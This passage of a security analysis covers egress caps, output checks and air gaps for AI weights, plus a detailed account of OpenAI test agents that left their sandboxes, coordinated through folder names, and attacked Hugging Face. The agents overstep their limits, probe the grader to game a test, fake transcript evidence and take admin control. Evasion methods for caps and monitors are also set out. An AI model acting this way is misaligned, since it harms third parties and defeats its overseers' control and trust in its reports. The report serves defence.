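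The third method resembles the game of twenty questions. Claude Haiku, a small model outside the cap, drafts an answer and writes ten yes-or-no questions about it. Claude Opus, the large model inside, answers each question with one bit, and Haiku uses the answers to revise the draft. The questions don't have to be sent to Opus, because the computers inside can generate the same questions by running an identical copy of Haiku.

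The table applies these results to a 1-terabyte model with 1 terabyte of daily text, assuming that the cap equals the compressed traffic.

| Method | Compressed size | Daily cap | Days to leave, all traffic | Days to leave, 1% of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 100% | 1,000 GB | 1 | 100 |
| General-purpose model | 18% | 180 GB | 5.6 | 560 |
| Models adapted to topics | 9% | 90 GB | 11 | 1,100 |
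| Short rewrites | about 3% | 30 GB | 33 | 3,300 |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 0.06–0.4% | 0.6–4 GB | 250–1,700 | 25,000–170,000 |

The method in the last row is far from practical use. Rinberg and colleagues tested it on problems that Haiku had got wrong and Opus had got right. With the ten answers, Haiku solved between 7% and 72% of them, depending on the test. The 72% comes from a set of only 12 problems. On 206 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test covering many subjects, the figure was 8%.

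Much of the improvement also had little to do with Opus. When Haiku answered its own questions, it rescued almost as many problems in most tests, and in two of the eight it did better without Opus. Opus also had the correct solutions to refer to, which a real service would not have.

Exact compression and short rewrites are more promising, but they also have practical problems. Exact compression works only if the sending and receiving computers calculate identical probabilities. GPUs round numbers slightly differently, and one small discrepancy can garble the rest of a message. The provider must also run the weaker model for every token it sends.

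These results fall well short of the compression that Greenblatt's example requires. At 9% of the original size, a token takes about 1.35 bits instead of a tenth of a bit, so the books for everyone on Earth would fill about 135 terabytes, more than the weights. Short rewrites might reduce this to 45 terabytes, but shortening a book that drastically would change its content. For now, compression can slow a theft by a factor of 10 to 30 but can't completely contain the weights.

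### Checking that answers are genuine

A thief can hide stolen data inside traffic that the cap permits. The formula then depends on how much hidden data each answer can carry undetected, which Rinberg and colleagues tried to limit in their 2025 paper.

Language models choose tokens partly at random, using numbers that a computer generates from a starting value called a seed. In the proposed system, the provider records the prompt, answer and seed for every request. A separate, trusted server then reruns a random sample of requests with the same seeds. Each rerun should produce almost the same answer unless the original contains hidden data, which would have changed some of its tokens.

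The same rounding differences that can spoil compression also mean that an honest run may not reproduce every token exactly. The trusted server therefore estimates how likely an honest run is to produce each token and flags the improbable ones. As in speculative decoding, the server can check many tokens at once, which is typically 3 to 10 times as fast as generating them one by one.

In tests on a model with 30 billion parameters, the method limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of the traffic. At that rate, stealing a 1-terabyte model through 1 terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of one. A thief who tried to go faster would risk triggering an alarm. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another, a difference that would greatly affect a security team's workload.

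The gains from checking and compression probably do not multiply. If half a per cent of 1 terabyte of daily traffic is hidden data, that is 5 gigabytes a day. Exact compression might shrink the total traffic to 90 gigabytes a day, but it would not shrink the hidden data, so the weights could still leave in 200 days.

Rinberg and colleagues suggest that a theft lasting months or years may not be worth the effort, because the model will be out of date by the end. This is a good argument if the thief wants to sell the model or compete with its owner, but it is weaker for a runaway system, since an outdated model can still break into computers and copy itself.

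The method also assumes that the attacker cannot tamper with the trusted server or its records, and has no other way to send data out. The check detects a compromised server whose answers differ from what the model would normally write. Its most important gap is that it passes suspicious text produced by the model itself, because running the model again produces the same text. The paper says that the method does not protect against a model that reveals its own weights as intended behaviour.

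### Smaller weights and necessary exceptions

Every limit on outgoing data depends on the weights being large. The next table shows how long files of different sizes would take to transfer out under a cap of 100 gigabytes a day. It includes open-weight models only as examples of size.

| Size of weights | Example | All traffic | 1% of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 GB | Qwen3.6-27B at 4 bits | 3.4 hours | 14 days |
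| 119 GB | the largest model copied in Palisade's tests | 1.2 days | 119 days |
| 1,000 GB | the model in the earlier examples | 10 days | 1,000 days |
| 1,400 GB | Kimi K3 at 4 bits | 14 days | 1,400 days |

One percent of the traffic would be enough to send out the smallest file in about the time it takes to discover a typical intruder. A company with a small model that was dangerous enough to need protection would have to set a much lower cap on outgoing data or rely on other defences.

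Thieves can also compress the weights. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) made one small model's weights 16 times smaller with little loss of ability. A larger model lost more, and their figures for greater compression are extrapolations. A 16-fold reduction would cut a 1,000-day transfer to 63 days, and a 10-day transfer to 15 hours. Defenders should therefore use the size of the smallest useful version of the weights in the formula, rather than the size of the file on their servers.

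Greenblatt later became somewhat less optimistic about egress limits because companies were turning to smaller models that reason for longer. A low cap still helps despite the longer reasoning, since most of that reasoning can stay inside the data centre while only the final answer goes to the customer.

The cap also slows the owner of the weights. Under a limit of 100 gigabytes a day, the company needs 10 days to move a terabyte of weights to another data centre, unless it makes an exception. An attacker might use any such exception to get the weights out. In 2025, Anthropic said it still had to reduce the exceptions to its security controls.

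Training across several data centres would need a very large exception to the cap on outgoing data. Google DeepMind's simulated run across eight sites required 0.84 gigabits per second, or about 9 terabytes a day, for a model with only 5 billion parameters. A company that trained this way would have to treat all its sites and the links between them as one protected area, and apply the cap only to data leaving that area. An intruder at any of the sites could then reach the weights without being limited by the cap.

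### Ways round a cap

An egress limit applies only to data sent over a network, so it does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a storage drive. A pocket-sized drive can hold several terabytes, enough for many of the largest models. Forcing a thief to enter the building still helps, because a runaway system would need a human accomplice and a foreign hacker could no longer steal the weights remotely.

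Limits also cannot protect weights that are already public, such as those that some of Palisade's agents had their targets download from Hugging Face.

A cap is even less effective against a runaway system that acts remotely through its permitted outputs. A daily allowance of 100 gigabytes is enough for 100 million one-kilobyte commands. Even if the cap were lowered to 0.6 gigabytes, the figure for the most extreme compression method, the system could still send 600,000 commands a day.

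The system might also not need to leave. Anthropic separately lists the danger that a model could start an unmonitored copy of itself on the company's own machines. That copy would have fast GPUs and direct access to the weights, and an egress limit would not restrict anything it did inside the data centre.

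## Natanz: what an air gap stops and what it lets through

The surest way to enforce an egress limit of zero is to have no network link, which is called an air gap. The best-documented failure of an air gap happened at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. A worm called Stuxnet reached the plant's control systems, which were not connected to the internet, and probably destroyed about a thousand centrifuges.

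The machines were centrifuges, which enrich uranium gas by spinning it about a thousand times a second. Small industrial computers called controllers set the speed of the rotors and worked the valves. Engineers programmed the controllers from ordinary Windows computers, often laptops. Stuxnet infected those computers and used them to change the code on the controllers.

### What carried it in

Stuxnet had at least two versions that spread differently. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues found in *Stuxnet 0.5* that the older version was circulating by November 2007. It spread only inside project files, in which engineers store the program for a controller, so somebody had to open an infected file on a computer with the right Siemens software. Langner thinks the attackers either installed it directly on an engineer's computer or passed along an infected file on a USB drive.

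The newer version appeared in 2009 and could also copy itself to USB drives and other computers on the same local network. Langner suspects from the code that the attackers had lost direct access to the engineers they once relied on, which is a reasonable guess.

In its *Stuxnet Dossier*, published in February 2011, the security company Symantec traced 12,000 infections by the newer version back to ten initial ones, in five organisations that all had a presence in Iran. It could do this because each copy held a record of the computers infected before it.

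Some of these were probably contractors of the kind Langner describes, which worked at Natanz but had weaker security than the plant. Their staff could carry infected laptops and drives past the guards and connect them to the most critical systems. Symantec suggests that Stuxnet took the last step on a USB drive, to a programming computer on no network, but labels its account of the attack as speculation. Nobody has published a record of that last step. The plant could hardly have kept all such visitors out, because somebody had to bring in the files to program the controllers.

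### Working without instructions

On computers with an internet connection, Stuxnet contacted servers from which the attackers could send it new code. The computers used to program the controllers probably had no internet connection, so the developers put everything needed for the sabotage into the worm itself. Newer copies could also update older ones over a local network.

The worm also had to trigger its own attack, and the older version did so when a particular combination of conditions occurred in the plant. It then recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them to the operators in a loop while it closed valves and let the gas pressure rise. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) reports that the worm attacked only six of the 18 cascades (groups of 164 connected centrifuges) in a section of the plant.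 Operators might have mistaken such limited damage for ordinary breakdowns.

The newer version followed a timetable. It sped the rotors up for 15 minutes, waited about 27 days, slowed them almost to a stop, brought them back to speed, and waited again before repeating the cycle.

The attackers had no live connection to the plant, so they had to prepare extensively. Symantec estimates that five to ten core developers may have needed six months, the plant's design documents and a copy of its control equipment for testing. Langner argues that they must also have tested the worm on working centrifuges filled with uranium gas. Even then, the plan could go out of date. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges in each cascade, which would have made the older attack useless.

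According to Langner, the worm also contained no way for the attackers to disable its code on infected controllers. In August 2010, Iran's national telecommunications provider blocked connections to the attackers' servers, which ended what control they had over the worm.

An AI agent inside an air gap would depend less on preparation, because it could examine the systems around it and change its plan. An outside attacker would have to smuggle in the model's weights and find hardware to run them. A laboratory that isolates its own model already has the weights and hardware inside the gap, so the gap, like an egress limit, would do little to protect the other computers there.

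### How long it took, and what it broke

Stuxnet infected its first organisation 12 hours after its developers compiled the 2009 version into a working program. Across the ten initial infections, this interval ranged from 12 hours to 28 days and averaged 19 days. These times cover only how long the worm took to reach the first organisations. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) write in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that it could have taken months more to reach the plant's control systems.

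The three researchers, also at the Institute for Science and International Security, estimated the damage from international nuclear inspectors' quarterly reports. In November 2009, Natanz had 8,692 centrifuges, its most up to then. By late January 2010, Iran had disconnected 11 cascades in one section, and it replaced about 1,000 centrifuges around that time. If Stuxnet was responsible, it took roughly five to seven months from its first infection in June 2009 to cause large-scale damage, including its own month-long waits.

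Iranian centrifuges often broke even without sabotage. Officials close to the inspectors put the normal failure rate at up to 10% a year, or about 870 machines at the November total. Iran therefore lost more centrifuges in a few months than it would normally lose in a year.

Stuxnet is the likely cause, but the evidence is circumstantial. After slowing the motors, the worm returned them to 1,064 hertz, almost exactly the design speed of Iran's centrifuges. Iran's president also acknowledged that hostile software had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges". But Albright and colleagues could not confirm that the plant used the motor power supplies the worm searched for, or rule out a batch of badly made centrifuges as the cause.

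The effect on the nuclear programme is harder to judge. Langner estimates a two-year setback, but production of enriched uranium rose while the centrifuges were failing, although it stayed far below their designed capacity. Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) reports that the institute later judged that the worm had helped slow the programme but had not stopped Iran from stockpiling enriched uranium.

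### How it spread beyond the plant

Langner thinks Stuxnet spread beyond Natanz through contractors who took infected laptops to their other clients, where more contractors picked up the worm. Remote connections between company networks then carried it across continents. He rejects the popular story that a programming error let the worm escape in 2010, when an engineer connected a laptop to an infected controller and later to the internet, because an infected controller held only the sabotage code, not the part that spreads.

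By late September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, about 60% of them in Iran. Their internet addresses were spread across more than 155 countries. The true number was higher, because Symantec could count only machines that contacted the attackers' servers, which an isolated computer cannot do.

Stuxnet spread through working relationships, not by trying random internet addresses as Slammer did. Those relationships could carry it from one isolated network into others, and leaving an air-gapped network was no harder for it than entering one.

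### Other malware that crossed air gaps

The security company ESET (2021) reviewed every publicly known malware family built to cross air gaps and found 17 over 15 years. All 17 used USB drives to carry data across, attacked Windows computers, and did some form of spying. About half could only bring information out. Once inside, these programs carried out fixed tasks, usually finding and copying files, and their operators couldn't change their instructions. Most of the others accepted only a few simple commands.

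More have appeared since. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes a spying group that used one set of tools at a South Asian embassy in Belarus from 2019 and another against a government body in the European Union from 2022 to 2024. In December 2025, the security company Zscaler discovered a North Korean campaign that used removable drives to carry commands in and stolen data out. In *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks*, Park (2026) attributes the campaign to a state-backed group.

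The embassy case shows how slow such a connection is. An embassy employee had to plug an infected drive into an isolated computer and click on a program disguised as a folder. The program wrote a description of the computer to the drive. When somebody next used the drive on a computer with internet access, the description went to the attackers, who sent back more programs. Those programs started only when somebody plugged the drive back into the isolated computer.

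If a drive carried across the air gap makes one round trip a day, a hundred commands, each sent after the reply to the last, would take 100 days, compared with 20 seconds over fibre to the far side of the Earth. This is one of the few delays that can slow a runaway system enough for people to respond.

An air gap also slows defenders' discovery of an attack. Security companies find much new malware through reports that their software sends back from customers' computers, and isolated computers send none. SecurityWeek cites a USB-based spying tool that dates from 2005 but was first publicly described in detail in 2014. Somebody uploaded the older version of Stuxnet to a public virus-scanning service in 2007, but no antivirus company understood what it was at the time.

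Nobody can work out from these cases how often air gaps fail, because the 17 families include only breaches or tools that somebody discovered. The total leaves out attacks that no one noticed, attempts that failed, and isolated networks that no one attacked. Four of the 17 came to light in the first half of 2020, so there may well be others. ESET says that breaking into an isolated network takes far more resources than breaking into a connected one. It attributes all the known tools to highly capable spying groups, which had those resources and got in despite the gap.

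### Signals too slow for weights

Researchers have also shown in laboratories that an infected computer can signal to a nearby receiver without a network or a drive. Measured data rates range from a few bits an hour to a few thousand bits a second. ESET found no publicly documented attack that used such a signal.

The size of the message matters a great deal for an AI system. The table compares two signalling rates with the data rate achieved by a person who carries out a one-terabyte drive once a week.

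| What leaves | 1 bit per second | 1,000 bits per second | Weekly drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 KB command | 2 h 13 min | 8 s | up to a week |
| 14 GB of weights | 3,500 years | 3.5 years | up to a week |
| 119 GB of weights | 30,000 years | 30 years | up to a week |
| 1 TB of weights | 250,000 years | 250 years | up to a week |

At 1,000 bits a second, the faster covert signal would take about 250 years to send a terabyte, which is 8 trillion bits. Covert signals are therefore too slow to threaten the weights of a large model, though they could carry a command or a password. A one-terabyte drive carried across the gap each week averages 13 megabits a second, 13,000 times as fast. A laboratory protecting its weights should worry first about drives and the people who carry them.

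### Weights, commands and persuasion

An air gap impedes stealing weights more than any other action, because somebody has to carry the weights out of the building. Writing a terabyte to a portable drive at 100 megabytes a second takes nearly three hours, which gives guards and monitoring software time to notice. A laboratory can also lock the ports on its computers and search people at the door. Natanz shows that these checks have to include contractors.

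An air gap makes remote control very slow, but an isolated model could do what Stuxnet's developers did and write a program that needs no further instructions. Somebody would have to carry the program across the gap. That might be easy, since writing code is one of the main uses of these models and staff would take the code out on purpose. Making the program work would be harder. Stuxnet's developers had design documents and test equipment, while the model would have to rely on its training and whatever files it could reach.

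An air gap does not impede persuasion if people read what the model writes. The known attacks offer little evidence about how well persuasion would work, because they relied on contractors who knew nothing of the worm or on crude tricks like the false folder. A model could also answer objections and adjust its request to the person. Requiring a second person to approve every transfer would help, particularly if that person never talked to the model.

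The main technical drawback of an air gap is that it delays security fixes. In August 2010, Microsoft fixed the flaw that Stuxnet used to spread from USB drives, but an isolated computer stayed vulnerable until somebody brought the update in, often on another drive. ESET researcher Alexis Dorais-Joncas warned that an air gap does not protect outdated systems or make up for poor staff habits.

Isolation makes a model less useful, which is probably a bigger obstacle for AI companies. An isolated model cannot browse the web, operate online services or answer customers over the internet. A company that sells access to a model can therefore isolate only the copies it uses for training, testing or internal research.

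### Who isolates frontier models in 2026

No leading AI company appears to run its strongest models entirely behind an air gap, though Anthropic limits egress partly to prepare for one. After OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox that was not air-gapped, security experts said in July 2026 that testing the most capable models may now require an air gap (Alspach, 2026, *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*).

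In October, OpenAI cut off internet access during frontier model training after a series of incidents, according to Campbell (2026) in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, reports that the models now use a stored copy of the web so they can still practise looking things up. This is a much stricter sandbox but probably not an air gap. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI also resumed internal use of its most advanced models, presumably over the company's own network.

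Governments have gone further by running AI models on isolated systems, mainly to protect their own secrets. In May 2024, Microsoft told Bloomberg that it had installed GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, for US intelligence agencies on a cloud with no internet connection. *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a newer service that lets US agencies run and train NVIDIA's open-weight models on isolated systems. Those models' original weights are public, so the air gap protects the agencies' data and any versions trained on it.

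A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 commits to putting the most capable AI to work in government, which may lead to more use of the strongest commercial models. Ondrejka (2026) supports that commitment in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*. Agencies keep many classified networks separate from the internet, so some frontier models probably run behind air gaps in 2026, while other copies of the same models are connected to the internet.

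## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: isolation with one open channel

OpenAI tested its models' hacking skills on computers that were not air-gapped, because some of the work required installing software or reading web pages. Each AI agent ran in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could all reach the same internal software repository. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents used that repository to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

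OpenAI and Hugging Face have each published a detailed account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote a partly independent one, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after studying at OpenAI's offices the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a group that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. Greenblatt, who proposed limiting outgoing data to protect weights, works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

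### A repository that every agent could reach

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in software. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

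The repository, a product named Artifactory, supplied software packages so that the agents would not have to contact public sites. It could itself fetch packages from the internet, which made it a possible way out. It also stored files where other agents could see them, so agents could possibly use it to communicate.

Agents found both uses of the repository months before the attack. On May 12, an agent that was missing a file left a note in the repository to ask whether another agent had it. Other agents found notes like this and began adding their own. OpenAI had given them all the same login, so they did not have to break in. On May 26, agents exploited a flaw to make the repository fetch web content for them.

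Horatau (2026) argues in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that this was an ordinary security failure, because a sandbox for hostile code should not share a networked component with every other sandbox, and designers should assume that something will eventually break out. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' ability to find previously unknown flaws. Horatau's explanation fits the message board well, since the agents did not need to exploit a flaw to create the first one. Getting onto the internet did take skill, but the repository's own connection gave the agents a target.

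### How 1,200 agents came to work together

Many agents looked for help because their tasks were impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

OpenAI erased the first board when it rebuilt the repository on July 6. Two days later, agents had found another way to leave messages, by writing them in the names of new folders. Three hours after the first message on the main new board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. The test involved tens of thousands of agents, so most never joined.

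Erasing the old messages did not remove what the model had learned. OpenAI had trained the research model while the earlier board existed, and later found that the training had sometimes rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate. OpenAI thinks this made the idea of using the repository more obvious to them.

Folder names are short, so agents wrote scripts to split each file across about 180 of them on average. They transferred nearly 5,900 files this way, in just over a million pieces. Each folder name in the published examples holds about 180 characters, enough to encode about 135 bytes of a file as text, so the total was probably around 140 megabytes. That is plenty for programs and stolen passwords, but sending the 119-gigabyte weights from Palisade's experiment the same way would have taken nearly 900 million folder names.

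The board also let other agents continue an agent's work after it had stopped, so stopping one agent no longer removed what it had discovered. One agent nearing the end of its allotted computation passed its notes to a new agent with the same task. The new agent went on to direct hundreds of others. Some agents ran experiments that might help the rest, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own results. On July 19, agents based on another unreleased model found a secret key that earlier agents had left in the repository and used it to regain administrator control.

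Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly hoped to learn from Hugging Face's systems how the test's grader worked. Hugging Face had first concluded that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. The agents had worked out how to calculate the correct answers, but they believed that the grader would read their records and reject any answer they had not obtained in the intended way. Among 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, about 60 mainly wanted information about the grader, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. An AI model classified the agents by motive, and the researchers did not have time to check its work carefully.

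The belief was wrong. OpenAI's grader did not read the records, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had and received full marks.

### Thirteen hours against 23 days

The table sets the agents' main actions beside the human response. Times are in UTC.

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Reached the internet through the repository | An OpenAI team noticed messages on the board and forbidden internet access |
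| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of the repository | OpenAI's responders traced an alert to the test and let it continue |
| July 4–7 | Overloaded the repository until it failed | OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the known flaws and resumed testing |
| July 8, 00:06 | Reached the internet again | No response reported |
| July 11, 04:38 | Obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server | Nobody connected Hugging Face's separate alerts in time |
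| July 11, 16:07 | Ran a first command on a Hugging Face worker | As above |
| July 12, by about 05:00 | Had administrative access across several clusters | As above |
| July 13, 14:14 | Took their last recorded action at Hugging Face | Hugging Face had cut their network access |
| July 16–17 | Continued working inside OpenAI | Hugging Face announced the intrusion, and OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
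| July 19 | Took control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | OpenAI received an alert and began stopping the test |
| July 20 | Had largely lost access | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face |

OpenAI reports that the agents went from running code on one worker to having administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. A worker here is a machine, or part of one, that processes datasets for Hugging Face's website, and a cluster is a group of machines that administrators manage together.

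Hugging Face's timeline suggests the agents were even faster. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), they fully controlled one of the underlying machines by 19:53 on July 11, less than four hours after their first command. At 22:43 they used a single stolen login that a configuration mistake had given administrator rights over several clusters. Like OpenAI's repository, that login connected systems that should have been separate.

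Network delay had almost no effect on this pace. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reports 17,613 recorded actions in about 108 hours, or one every 22 seconds. On July 11, the busiest day, the rate was one every 11 seconds. A 200-millisecond round trip for every action would have added 59 minutes, less than 1% of the campaign, even if the agents had worked one at a time. With hundreds working in parallel, it would have mattered less. On July 12, the agents collected passwords and keys from workers in four cloud regions.

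The agents' command channel was much slower than the network because the workers checked it only every five seconds. A hundred commands sent one after another would have waited about four minutes in total. The agents were still able to use it to take over several clusters in half a day.

Most of the recorded actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). These failures did little to slow the agents, which could quickly try another approach. The failed actions also gave Hugging Face's staff more records to read.

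About 58 hours passed between the first leak of internal data and the last recorded action at Hugging Face. The company's security tools produced warnings, but noze reports that nobody raised their priority or connected them as the attack spread. Much of the attack took place over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a serious warning now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

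Luck also helped end the attack. At about 01:30 on July 12, many agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an unrelated process shut them down. Activity fell sharply well before Hugging Face removed the remaining agents, but those agents still downloaded private source code on July 13.

### An alert that people acted on too late

OpenAI had better opportunities to intervene than Hugging Face did. On June 27, a monitoring tool detected an agent scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the repository as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

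Part of the delay therefore came from human judgement, since people already knew about the behaviour that later made the attack possible. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not understand the importance of the message board at the time. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach 23 days after that alert, about 42 times as long as the agents had taken to spread through Hugging Face's clusters.

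Stopping that test in June might not have prevented the July attack, which came from later runs. Removing the shared repository probably would have prevented an attack by that route. OpenAI instead blocked the flaws it knew about and brought a rebuilt repository online at 01:16 on July 6. Agents reached the internet through it less than 47 hours later.

Even a response within hours was too slow on July 19. An alert arrived at 12:03, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, from a cloud storage system. They also took full control of a machine and created a new administrator account. One agent solved its assigned task three minutes before the shutdown began.

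OpenAI and Hugging Face had each held part of the evidence for days before OpenAI learned, almost by accident, of its role in the Hugging Face attack. On July 20, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face logins among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already done so because it had seen an attacker using them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

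Safeguards on commercial AI models also slowed Hugging Face's staff, but not the attacking agents, whose safeguards OpenAI had turned off. When the staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack code. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers and did in hours what they say would usually take days. The safeguards may well prevent other attacks.

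### Which barriers held

Several barriers did exactly what their designers intended and still failed to contain the agents.

| Barrier | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sandboxes | Keep each agent's code away from the machine beneath it | Failed on July 9, when agents gained full control of the surrounding virtual machine |
| OpenAI's outbound network controls | Block direct connections to the internet | Blocked a direct attempt, but the agent went through the repository |
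| OpenAI's software repository | Supply packages without direct internet access | Became a message board and a route to the internet |
| Hugging Face's list of permitted addresses | Restrict where dataset software could fetch data | Checked remote addresses but not files on the worker itself |
| Hugging Face's checks for bots and proxies | Reject suspicious automated visitors | Blocked some attempts, but agents also had leaked logins |
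| Hugging Face's private network | Keep outsiders away from source code | Failed after agents stole a key to it |
| Modal's cloud platform | Keep customers' systems apart | Held, though agents took over one customer's container |

noze reports that Hugging Face used a list of permitted addresses, or allowlist, to control which remote sites its dataset software could contact. This restriction could work as intended and still not stop the attack, because the agents needed no forbidden connection. They got the software to read private files on its own machine, then received the results through Hugging Face's ordinary public service.

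Other traffic restrictions at most slowed the agents. According to noze, when a block prevented direct outgoing connections, the agents relayed traffic through an application on Hugging Face's own site. They sent most other messages through popular public services, such as text-sharing sites. Blocking addresses with bad reputations would not have stopped these messages, because those services have good reputations.

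When the agents first gained access to the internet in July, they could load web pages but not submit forms or send data, according to Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an independent study of files the agents left online. They got around this by storing pieces of code in almost a million shortened web links and having other online services run the code.

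They soon had a better base outside OpenAI, a poorly protected testing application that someone was running on Modal. According to OpenAI's timeline, they were running code there at 08:30 on July 9, about 32 hours after they first reached the internet. Hugging Face's timeline gives the time as 04:01. Read-only access may explain part of the delay between reaching the internet and running code on Modal. That delay of a day or so would have helped defenders if any had been watching.

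According to a Hugging Face statement that Schneier reproduces, this outside base had no direct network path to Hugging Face's cluster. The agents did not need one, because anyone with an account could upload a dataset for the company's machines to process. Blocking such uploads would have meant closing part of the service.

Limits on permissions worked better in some cases. One GPT-5.6 agent obtained a worker's login, but Hugging Face's systems refused its requests for wider access. The agents gained permission to change some source code, but Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes in its published software. The agents also read an internal database without altering it, and network records rule out bulk copying from it.

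The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to contain test material. Dubach warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that this number covers only customer content. The agents also reached an internal database, production clusters, secrets and source code.

The agents themselves set one limit. An agent found a way to send email and asked the others whether it should contact a researcher for access to a private dataset. Another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped the idea. Such restraint was rare. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but more than 90% of those active on the board during the main attack joined in.

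### No report of stolen weights

None of the three main accounts reports model weights leaving OpenAI. OpenAI says it had shut down the research model's known workloads and locked down the corresponding weights by July 23. But it found and shut down one more version on July 29. It moved the affected versions to restricted storage.

In OpenAI's report, the largest file the agents copied is a 731-megabyte private dataset, which they downloaded into OpenAI's network rather than sending out. A 119-gigabyte set of weights is about 163 times as large. The agents' stated aims also gave them little reason to take weights. But they gained broad control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure on July 19, and the outside investigators did not examine how far that compromise went. The main evidence that no weights left is therefore that OpenAI has not said any did.

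Unlike the agents in Palisade's experiment, these agents acted remotely while the models directing them stayed at OpenAI. When many of the agents stopped on July 12, the attack lost most of its force, and nobody had to find copies of the models elsewhere. If OpenAI had known about the attack, it could have ended it at any point by shutting down the test.

### What the investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. Their agreement covered June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the records they studied came from July 7 or later. They did not investigate the events in May or the July 19 attack on OpenAI's infrastructure, and they did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or response. The account of what OpenAI's staff knew, and when, therefore comes from the company's own report, although OpenAI says the security company CrowdStrike checked some of the report's main findings.

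OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators say that, apart from the cuts they mention, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI for the analysis.

The volume of records was a bigger problem. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them. The model made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. It was also one of the two models in the attack, and although the investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, they could not rule this out.

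The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence, faking commands or results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but a more careful fake would have been harder to spot. The investigators estimate that their transcripts cover slightly more than 90% of the activity on the message board between July 7 and July 13, so the figures of 1,200 and 700 agents are good approximations.

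Other evidence supports the general account. Swarm traces decoded more than 80,000 pieces of attack code from public links, and Hugging Face confirmed that they matched its own findings. The links had stayed online for over two months after the attack, and Hugging Face had not known about that particular list of links.

### How OpenAI changed its network isolation

On July 20, OpenAI blocked the test from running anywhere in the company. It initially denied all outbound network access from the research sandboxes, deleted their private links to a service that fetched web pages, and required every job to run in its own small virtual machine. It also removed the shared software repository from that environment, which closed the route that the repairs of July 5 and 6 had left open.

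The longer-term design restricts outbound traffic to a short list of approved destinations. It puts two separate layers of network controls around high-risk jobs, one at the sandbox and one at the surrounding cluster, so a flaw in one layer should not be enough to let a job out. Other controls are supposed to stop a job from changing its own network boundary. Agents did this on July 19, when they created new connections between OpenAI's cloud systems and the internet.

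The new rules for high-risk jobs also forbid indirect internet access. In July, the outbound controls stopped a direct connection, but the repository provided an indirect one. OpenAI now has to check every service a sandbox can reach and every system those services can reach, which is much harder than blocking one connection.

OpenAI is also trying to get its staff to respond faster. Automated monitors now read the models' reasoning and actions, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a serious sign of trouble. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. That hour is much shorter than the 13 hours the agents needed at Hugging Face, and pausing by default directly addresses the mistake of June 27.

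OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but an attack that investigators have already studied is easier to detect than a new one.

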